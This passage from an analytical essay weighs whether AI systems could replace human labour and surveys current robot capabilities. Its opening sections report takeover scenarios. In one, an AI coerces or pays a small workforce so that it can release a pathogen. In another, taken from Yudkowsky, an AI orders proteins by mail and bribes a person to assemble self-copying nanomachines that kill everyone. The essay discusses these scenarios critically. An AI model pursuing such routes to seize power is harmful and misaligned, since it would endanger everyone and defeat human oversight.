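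Most of these difficulties would shrink if an AI system needed only a few thousand workers. Cotra says that at this point "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very important. Three thousand people are fewer than one in every two million alive today. The AI system might find that many people willing to work for it out of loyalty or for money, or it could hold them by force at a few guarded sites. If it could also protect them from a pathogen, it could release the pathogen without losing its power supply. The self-destruction argument would then fail even though the AI system was not yet self-sufficient. People outside the group could no longer gain leverage by striking, because the AI system would not need their work.

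A small workforce has its own weaknesses. Each worker would be harder to do without, so a few dozen who refused to work at a critical moment might stop a vital plant. A government that knew who the workers were could offer them protection or remove them. How much this would hinder an AI system depends on the workers' skills. The system could easily replace someone who only follows instructions through an earpiece, but not one of the few engineers who can repair a lithography machine. For this reason, Cotra also asks how much expertise the remaining people would need.

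She expects a confusing period in which AI systems do most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody is sure how hard it would be to replace the last human workers. Governments might believe they could still stop the AI systems by withdrawing human labour when this was no longer true. The AI systems might underestimate how much they still needed people and attack too soon.

### Machines that grow

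All of these estimates assume that AI systems would run on industry much like today's, with robots in place of workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, claims in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a sufficiently capable system with some means of affecting the outside world could bypass this industry and gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

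In Yudkowsky's example, the system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone, who doesn't know that the client is an AI, to mix the proteins, which assemble themselves into a microscopic factory. The factory builds stronger machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria". They copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere and into people's bodies, and kill everyone at the same moment.

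*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains why they think such machines are possible. Algae already copy themselves using sunlight, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Proteins can make harder materials, such as bone. Evolution could improve these designs only through small changes that were each useful at the time, but an engineer could plan many changes at once and use stronger chemical bonds.

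Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which analyses machines that would build things by moving atoms into place. They say a superintelligence with this technology could make tiny factories that double in number every hour and join to build larger structures, such as power plants. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, so one gram of these factories would become about a tonne in 20 hours if no resource ran short.

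Algae show that a machine can copy itself without mines, roads or workers. But an alga copies only itself, while a self-sufficient AI would also have to copy the computers it runs on. Microscopic machines that could kill everyone might not be able to repair a data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence could probably work out how to build microscopic self-copying machines, but that their book's argument doesn't depend on this. The book's takeover scenario doesn't use them.

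*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, looks at how far real research had got. It describes a collaboration that set out in the early 2000s to build diamond structures by placing atoms mechanically. A tool of this size has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break that bond at the right moment, because it can't grip by friction. In one set of simulations, the tool was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. It failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip, because the atoms tended to come away with the tool. A later paper claimed that the germanium tip worked reliably in a better simulation, which titotal doubts. The calculations also suggested that two of these tools would fuse if their loaded tips met.

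The only experimental team, led by the University of Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, did worse. After ten months it had only a few images of the diamond surface, all too poor to show whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that factories of the kind Drexler described are at least sixty years away, if they are possible at all. Earlier forecasts have done badly. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010. A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also pointed out that Yudkowsky had been describing much the same route from mail-order proteins for at least ten years.

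These objections are much stronger against diamond machines than against tiny machines in general. In the comments below the post, titotal gives the diamond version a chance of 10 percent at most, but is more than 95 percent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible. Researchers have already built simple devices from folded DNA. But another commenter noted that machines made from softer materials would behave more like living cells, in which each step succeeds only some of the time and other machinery has to repair and recycle the failures.

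An AI system would also need time in the laboratory. If it relied on human technicians, titotal argues, the work would go at human speed. People would first have to build any automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that a fast and intelligent system could learn more from old data, run many tests at once and invent quicker ones. They concede that the need for experiments may still limit its speed.

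Their examples support a modest version of this reply. They cite the Human Genome Project, which used improved methods to map most of the genome in its last two years. But the project finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, because the better methods took time to develop. They also point out that Einstein's theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before anyone tested it on new observations. Astronomers had already measured that orbit, whereas Moriarty's team was struggling to get usable measurements.

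One commenter nevertheless guessed that a million superintelligences, with an obedient nation of people to do their laboratory work, would have about a 50 percent chance of inventing some kind of powerful microscopic factory within a few years. The commenter admitted that the number was a wild guess. In reply, titotal doubted that the secret would stay inside the nation, and pointed out that the technology can't help an AI system defeat humanity if it arrives only afterward.

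Robotics could still determine what happened to people after an AI system took power. An AI system that commanded an obedient nation might already be powerful enough to rule, and would want the new machines to stop depending on its subjects. It would not have to invent them secretly or quickly. Sixty years of difficult experiments would seriously hinder a surprise attack, but a ruler could wait that long if its workers stayed loyal.

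## What can robots do on their own today?

Cotra and Lee make such different forecasts partly because they judge present robots differently. The most useful survey of those robots is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It covers 14 concrete tasks from industry, housework and navigation. For each task, Rivière and Denain looked at the best robot available, whatever its shape, and assessed how reliable, fast and expensive it was and whether it could cope with objects and places that were not in its training.

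Rivière and Denain counted only autonomous robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that five million industrial robots were operating around the world in 2025. Most of these don't count, because a typical factory arm repeats one programmed movement thousands of times. Rivière and Denain reviewed published evidence and interviewed roboticists but ran no trials, so most of the success rates they report come from the companies that built the robots.

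### Fourteen tasks and five grades

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC case; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
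| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in the real world, within a limited area or role | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven value and adequate safety and quality | Pick and place varied items; navigate underwater |

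Furniture assembly and cooking rank lowest partly because Rivière and Denain set demanding rules. The furniture robot must assemble a model it has never trained on, and the cooking robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Existing robots also fell well short of easier versions. A robot at Berkeley positioned planks for a shelf while a person drove every screw. Zippy, a pair of robot arms that some professional chefs use, cooks meat at about 60 percent of human speed, but people peel and chop the ingredients first.

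### Moving about and handling things

Navigation is the most mature ability in the review. A robot can stray ten centimetres while crossing a room without consequence, but the same error would make its hand miss a glass. Travelling also involves little of the complicated contact that simulators represent badly, so training in simulation carries over better. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, trained its robot's balancing layer of software entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, and then moved it directly to real machines.

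Robots can therefore work on their own even in some harsh environments. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater robot, can inspect pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks in remote mines. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, where the radio delay ruled out a pilot on Earth. Battery life often limits robots more than terrain does, and the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours.

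Robots that handle objects have reached production mainly in warehouses, where the owner can arrange everything around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in an area that people don't enter, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to move it to the right place. Based on their interviews, Rivière and Denain estimate that such systems are more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent.

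Arranging a workplace this way costs money. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes an estimate by Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey that only about $20 of every $100 a company spends on deploying robots pays for the machine itself, and the rest pays for systems that protect people from it.

This pattern means that an AI system trying to do without people could automate ore hauling and pipeline inspection more easily than repairs, which look more like the cable task. In that task, cables twist and sag, the case hides them from the camera, and the robot's hand has to fit inside. Robots have put plugs into exposed ports, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots connect flexible cables to battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. But when Epoch published its review, no robot had attempted the whole job inside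 a PC case.

### The numbers behind the middle grades

Robots have high success rates on some of the tasks that Epoch graded "validated in lab." A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help and a 99.4 percent success rate, or about five failures. According to the review, it worked at roughly 60 percent of a person's speed, but it averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so that estimate holds only if a person takes a full minute per napkin. In commercial use, DYNA's system folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99 percent passed a quality check. The company reported these results itself, and they are for flat, uniform items.

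Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that develops robot foundation models, works with more varied clothing. It reports 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Its π0.6 model could also fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, which few companies had demonstrated. But the robot takes about five times as long as a person on simple items, and about twenty times as long on a T-shirt that starts inside out.

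The main evidence for parcel sorting was an hour of unedited video from Figure. Its humanoid turned packages to expose their barcodes, moved cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, and spread out plastic packages more gently so that a scanner could read them. Figure claims 95 percent accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and the video gave no evidence that it could handle other types of package.

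Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, though, 20 hours of sorting amount to only five hours of a person's work. A robot would need to reach 40 percent of human speed to replace one eight-hour shift.

### One mistake in a hundred

A 99 percent success rate may be good enough for napkins because a bad fold doesn't spoil the next one. In furniture assembly, by contrast, a misplaced part can ruin everything that follows. Suppose that a job has *n* steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p* independently of the others, and any failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then *p*ⁿ, which for a job of 100 steps gives

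0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a robot that averages one mistake in 100 steps finishes 37 percent of its jobs, and one that averages a mistake in 1,000 steps finishes about 90 percent. To finish 99 percent, a robot can make only one mistake in 10,000 steps.

The formula underestimates how often robots succeed if they can notice and correct their mistakes. If the first robot could always detect a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, it would fail a given step twice only 0.01² = 0.0001 of the time, and would finish about 99 percent of the jobs. But not every mistake can be corrected. A robot can pick up a sock it dropped but can't undo overcooking pasta, which is one reason Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard.

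Long jobs also require a robot to remember what it has already done. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of activity by compressing its earlier observations into text. The most impressive demonstrations still involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most, whereas rebuilding a car engine takes hours.

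### New models in unfamiliar homes

The most informative result since Epoch's review comes from Figure, which tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and the data it used to teach the tasks did not include the toys, towels or bedding in the test. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the corners met to within an inch. It also had to make beds. Partial success earned no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

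Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. An otherwise identical model that wasn't pretrained on Index, Figure's large collection of human behaviour data, succeeded in 9 percent.

All-or-nothing scoring understates how often a robot succeeds at each step of a task. If a robot fully tidied 56 percent of living rooms with 14 toys each, and had the same independent chance of success with every toy, its success rate per toy would be 0.56^(1/14), or about 96 percent. A robot that fully tidied 9 percent of the rooms would succeed with about 84 percent of the toys. On these assumptions, the pretraining would have reduced failures from about one toy in six to one in 25. This is only an illustration, because the published 56 percent is an average over all the tasks.

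Only the homes and objects were new to the robot in Figure's "zero-shot" test. The company had already trained it elsewhere to tidy, fold towels and make beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results come from Figure itself and have not been independently peer reviewed. They still deserve more weight than a typical video, because Figure set the scoring rules beforehand, used blind evaluation and published a result in which the robot failed 44 percent of the time.

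Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, from April 2026, folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company says experienced human operators did about as well the first time they steered the robot through the task.

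The same model had much more trouble with an unfamiliar task. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 5 percent of its attempts to use an air fryer unaided and 95 percent with human guidance. It isn't clear how unfamiliar the task was. The Decoder points out that the training data included recordings of another robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence considers those recordings quite different from its test, but concedes that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data.

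Other developers have also released new models. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, Skild AI's S1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which the company announced in July as bringing "whole-body intelligence" to robots. There is less evidence that new models have solved the problem of transfer. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that advanced robots, including one that runs Gemini Robotics, can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

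### Robots at work

The humanoids now working in factories mostly load, carry and sort. At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids handled more than 60,000 parts in a year with a success rate above 98 percent, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They ran for around 1,000 hours. Judging by the number of parts, this seems to be the total for all the robots, or only about 80 hours each.

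A Kuavo humanoid robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to complete a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15. At that pace, a 2 percent failure rate would mean about two failures an hour, so someone would have to stay nearby. The robots could not grip the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. Engineers then had to keep adding data from the production line to deal with oil stains, changing light and people walking past. City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to take over wiring, welding or painting in car production for at least another eight years.

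Western pilots have involved similar work. Market Business News reports that Figure's previous humanoid, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless network for the pilot. Jacobs reports that Agility Robotics has deployed hundreds of its Digit humanoids to pick up and carry items in warehouses. Agility listed its shares in November 2026. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, expects the company's quarterly reports to give outsiders better information about how such robots compare with human workers and how often they break down.

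Specialised machines can do more unusual jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its models. A customer records demonstrations, trains the model on them, tries it on a robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Actor, has a wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah with no operator inside the machine. Another customer, Almond, has a two-armed robot that, after four days of this process, could smooth the edges of spacers used in robots of its own kind. Almond wants the robot to build itself one day, but smoothing spacers is one small step in its assembly. The service is at an early stage. Some users had network problems, and Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reports that investors were discussing that valuation before the company had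 earned anything.

Home robots still depend on people. The company 1X advertises its Neo humanoid for $20,000, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. According to *Market Business News*, Neo will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to help with unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said the public might be able to buy its Optimus humanoid by the end of 2027, according to *Media Monitor*.

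Unitree, the Chinese company whose humanoids perform martial arts on television, has cut its average price by 72 percent in two years. But lower prices have not yet led to much useful work. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that over 60 percent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainment, research or gathering data.

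Several larger deployments are still plans. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports that the British company Humanoid aims to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German supplier, by 2032. The first phase is due to begin in December 2026 and includes handling boxes. The logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

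### Which of Epoch's grades are out of date?

Laundry folding has the strongest case for a higher grade. In February, Rivière and Denain kept it at "validated in lab" because no robot was folding the full range of basic clothing commercially. *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (中村, 2026) reports that Weave Robotics now uses Physical Intelligence's models in robots that fold laundry at a San Francisco laundry, and Jacobs reports that several of the city's laundromats use Weave's machines. A laundromat presumably handles more varied clothing than DYNA's commercial clients, so "pilot deployment" now fits better. That grade allows the robot occasional help.

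The case for upgrading parcel sorting is weaker. Infobae reports that Figure's Helix 02 ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, which is much better evidence of endurance than an hour of video. But a pilot also requires that a real workplace use the robot, and a long run alone doesn't show that. Ultra, another company that uses Physical Intelligence's models, packs orders in warehouses, but packing is a different job from sorting parcels on a belt.

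Helix 2.5 strengthens the evidence for bedroom tidying, but the task's grade stays the same because Figure was testing the robot, not supplying a service. Hindustan Times reports that the start-up Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to bring a cleaning humanoid to customers' homes. This could count as a pilot if the robot works autonomously. However, Tau also uses the visits to collect training data, which companies often do by steering a robot remotely.

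There is no comparable case for upgrading the seven tasks in the two lowest grades. For example, Helix 02 can unload a dishwasher, but Epoch's kitchen task also includes cleaning the surfaces and putting everything away. Robots were already relatively good at the dishwasher part of that task in February.

### Why demonstrations mislead

In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, faster than any person has. This doesn't show that it could also stack shelves, because a runner or dancer mostly deals with its own body and the ground. As Brian Machado, the head of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." A robot stacking shelves has to handle objects such as a bag of crisps, which changes shape when a hand closes on it.

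A robot can practise a routine so often in simulation that it performs it beautifully without responding to its surroundings. Jim Fan, director of robotics at NVIDIA, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. If a kerb or a small child gets in the way, the robot can't adapt and falls over, according to Hindustan Times.

Editing can hide other weaknesses. A company may film many attempts and publish only the best, or cut the video before an assistant resets the objects for another try. Some of the bedroom-tidying videos that Rivière and Denain reviewed ran at up to ten times normal speed. Skild AI varied the speed within a video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so it was hard to tell how long the robot took. A continuous hour at normal speed, like Figure's parcel video, is more informative.

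Some demonstrations also rely on a hidden human operator. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in October 2024, and Musk told the guests that the robots would walk among them. According to Understanding AI, people were clearly controlling the robots remotely. NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask* reports that when 1X launched its Neo robot as ready for consumers, a person was steering it from off to the side. Such demonstrations can still show what the hardware can do. If a person can pour a drink by controlling the robot's arms, its joints and motors are good enough for the task, and the missing part is a policy that can control them.

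A robot may also be autonomous but have practised for exactly the scene in the video. Physical Intelligence trained its robots separately on each of several everyday challenges, and they still succeeded only about 52 percent of the time. In one challenge, a robot unlocked a door with a key. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock.

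In factories, training a robot for one job may be enough. Understanding AI's reporter watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. The company had to retrain it for every new product, and says that newer installations are twice as fast. Retraining might be acceptable in a warehouse that seldom changes its stock, but not in a household that buys a new saucepan or for a repair robot that meets a different fault every day. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity. For this reason, Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a skill will transfer unless a demonstration explicitly tests it.

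### What the leaderboards measure

Published success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks and rules. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Helix 2.5's 44 percent failure rate doesn't show that it is twice as good as other robots, because Figure chose its own tasks and trained for them.

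Public leaderboards at least test different policies on the same tasks. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares three leaderboards. One of them, RoboLab-120, runs entirely in simulation and mostly tests picking things up and putting them down. NVIDIA's staff run every test, which makes cheating difficult but limits the number of entries. One of NVIDIA's own models ranked first and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 ranked second.

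RoboArena uses real robot arms of a single type, again mostly for moving objects from place to place. Volunteers run two policies on the same task and judge which did better, and a rating system similar to the one for chess players turns these judgements into a ranking. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains the attraction of this approach, which is that it needs fewer of the expensive physical trials. In the standard chess formula, the chance that policy A beats policy B is

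P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64 percent of the time. It doesn't reveal how often A completes the task, because a policy can win a comparison by failing less badly.

Competitors can also exploit crowdsourced evaluation. Some teams signed up to judge policies for RoboArena but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, and the organisers now mark entries whose ratings rest on few trials. But organisers need substantial resources to run the tests themselves. The researcher behind the leaderboard comparison once helped run a contest in which robots had to find an object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered the simulated version, and the organisers briefly tried three entries on a real robot.

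MolmoSpaces covers a wider range of tasks, including some for robots that move around, but only in simulation. Some of its leading entries combine foundation models with older planning methods, while single neural networks dominate the other two leaderboards. No policy leads on all three. None of the leaderboards comes close to measuring what a factory owner would most want to know, such as how many hours a robot can work before it needs help.

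A model can also rank high and still have a low success rate. Multiverse Computing, which makes compressed versions of other companies' models, reports a score of 20.5 percent for the original π0.5 on MolmoSpaces, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The same model, by then more than a year old, had ranked second on NVIDIA's leaderboard.

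## What holds robots back: data, software or hardware?

Low success rates like these could come from too little training data, poor software or inadequate hardware. The cause matters because better AI would affect each one differently. A better model could improve existing robots as soon as their owners installed it, but it couldn't make a gripper narrower or give a fingertip a sense of touch. Better AI might also ease a shortage of data by learning more from each example, but people or robots would still have to produce the examples.

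### A hundred thousand years of reading

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but there is no comparable record of physical skill. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that people don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. Even with a description, a robot would still have to learn which commands to send to its motors. The ideal training record therefore pairs video with those commands, but internet video doesn't include them.

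Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model. Someone who read 250 words a minute and never slept would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of lasted about one year. He writes that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot will be available in 100,000 years.

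This forecast assumes that the pace of recording stays the same. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. At $20 an hour, the operators' wages would come to about $17.5 billion. With 100,000 robots recording for eight hours a day, the work would take three years. The largest technology companies could afford that, although the robots would cost extra. But they would waste the money if the operators spent all those hours folding towels, because a general-purpose robot needs recordings of many different tasks, objects and places.

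No one knows whether robots need as much data as language models. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says they will need much more because training robots is more complex. On the other hand, a vision-language-action model (VLA) has already learned some of what it needs from pretraining, such as what a teapot is.

### Where more data could come from

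Goldberg compares four sources of data.

| Source | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About one year in the largest dataset he knew of | Eight hours of work produce eight hours of data |
| Video of people | About 35,000 years on YouTube | Shows no motor commands, and only approximate hand movements |
| Simulation | As much as a company will pay to compute | Represents contact badly |
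| Robots at work | 22 years from one company's parcel machines | Covers only jobs that robots can already do |

Teleoperation records a robot's movements exactly, but it limits what the robot can learn. Benjie Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that an operator typically repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. A policy that imitates these recordings will be no more dexterous than the operator was while controlling the robot.

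Goldberg doubts that video can fill the gap soon, because software can't accurately reconstruct three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Newer results suggest that robots may not need such accuracy. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that robot foundation models become able to learn from human video as they scale. *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) reports that adding this video roughly doubled performance in situations that only the human footage had covered. Figure's home trial also showed a large gain from pretraining on human behaviour data. Both companies tested their own models, though. The household chores in Figure's trial also tolerate small errors, so the result reveals little about finer work such as connecting cables.

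Simulation supplies motor commands as well as images, but it models contact poorly. This matters a great deal in manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Robots that already have jobs can collect data as they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered its 22 years of recordings in four years, while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. The recordings cover only a narrow range of work. Goldberg proposes starting with such jobs and combining AI with conventional engineering, which uses explicit models of geometry and physics, so that the robots are reliable enough to sell. Their data can then help them learn a related skill, as Ambi's machines did when they moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. If this is the best route, the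 supply of data will grow only as fast as customers buy robots.

Results from 2026 suggest that developers may not need to collect separate data for every task. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people and robots' own attempts. According to the website Live in the Future, π0.7 matched the company's specialist models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. An hour of data may therefore be useful for several tasks, which makes Goldberg's total less daunting.

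### The unused computing power

A developer with plenty of good data would normally train a larger model on it. Epoch AI found that in August 2025 the largest manipulation models typically used about 1 percent as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields. It estimated the training compute of 26 models that had controlled real robots, and compared the trend among the 14 leading ones with that of frontier AI.

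Even 1 percent overstates how much of the training involved robots, because Epoch includes the computation used to train any language or vision model the robot model was built on. The largest amount of robotics-specific training, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10²³ calculations. Training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as many.

Several organisations that build the best robot models also build much larger AI systems, so they could presumably have used more computing power for their robot models if they had expected it to help. Epoch suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints both hold them back. If those constraints eased, the companies could scale up quickly with computing power they already have, and robots might improve much faster than their past record suggests. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* treats data as the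 main constraint and also suggests that this could change quickly.

The compute figures can't establish that robots are held back by a lack of data. They might look much the same if developers lacked a good training method, or if robots needed small models to react in time. Epoch based its view about data on the opinions of robotics experts. Its figures leave out models whose training compute it couldn't estimate, including Gemini Robotics, and predate the robot models of 2026.

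### Hands that cannot feel

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks most makers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that dexterity depends on touch, which their robots barely sense and their videos don't record. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

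His argument begins with the successes of machine learning in other fields. For speech recognition, engineers first divide the raw sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs. Image recognition uses a network structure that copies parts of the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. In all three cases people already knew how to capture, store and replay the important information, which nobody can yet do for touch.

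Brooks then describes how much people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some nerve endings detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. When the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots can't learn human dexterity from video alone. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

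The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman eventually lit the match, even though she had relied on touch all her life until then. One reader objected that an algorithm might learn the same task from completely different signals. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag's inner pocket, recognise the objects there and pull out the right one. That is a good answer for work the eyes can't follow, but in much manual work people can see what their hands are doing.

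If Brooks is right, the hardware and data problems are partly the same problem, because recording touch requires good sensors. A group at MIT has begun to address both by attaching a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers, and sensors in those fingers record each contact. No AI system, however capable, could recover this information from old videos, because they don't contain it.

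### Strength, wear and batteries

Robot hands are also weaker than human ones. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, which its maker calls the world's most advanced five-fingered robotic hand, can carry 4 kg. NASA's Robonaut 2 managed 9 kg, but it flew to the space station in 2011, so it is a poor guide to current products. A newer hand from Unitree has 94 touch sensors, while a human hand has about 180 times as many receptors.

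Electric motors are one cause of the weakness. They work much less well when engineers shrink them to fit inside a finger, and at the smallest sizes they produce mostly heat. Tesla gets around this in its Optimus humanoid by pulling the fingers with cables, which gives the hand 22 independent movements. But complex hands are hard to use. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot that had a hand with 22 independent movements on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other. He used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks.

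Industry has also chosen simple hands. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of gripper with two parallel jaws. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial jobs. Companies have instead adapted some of the work to simple hands. For example, shippers now use soft packages that suction cups can pick up easily.

A robot must also keep working. In the Asterisk debate, Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. Lee argues that a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would not be worth buying, however skilled it was. Short battery life matters less in a factory, where a robot can recharge or swap batteries, than at a remote power line.

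Lee's best evidence is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels with no hands that carries lunches at four miles an hour. It seemed to work very well when he saw it six years before the debate, and he expected such robots to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, and that profits were too small to pay for much human help.

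Legs also make a robot more dangerous to people nearby. A humanoid balances by moving its legs fast and hard, so it can injure someone if it falls. Because mass grows with the cube of height, Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall as another of the same shape needs at least eight times as much energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized humanoid when it walks. A wheeled base avoids most of this risk.

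### The case for better brains

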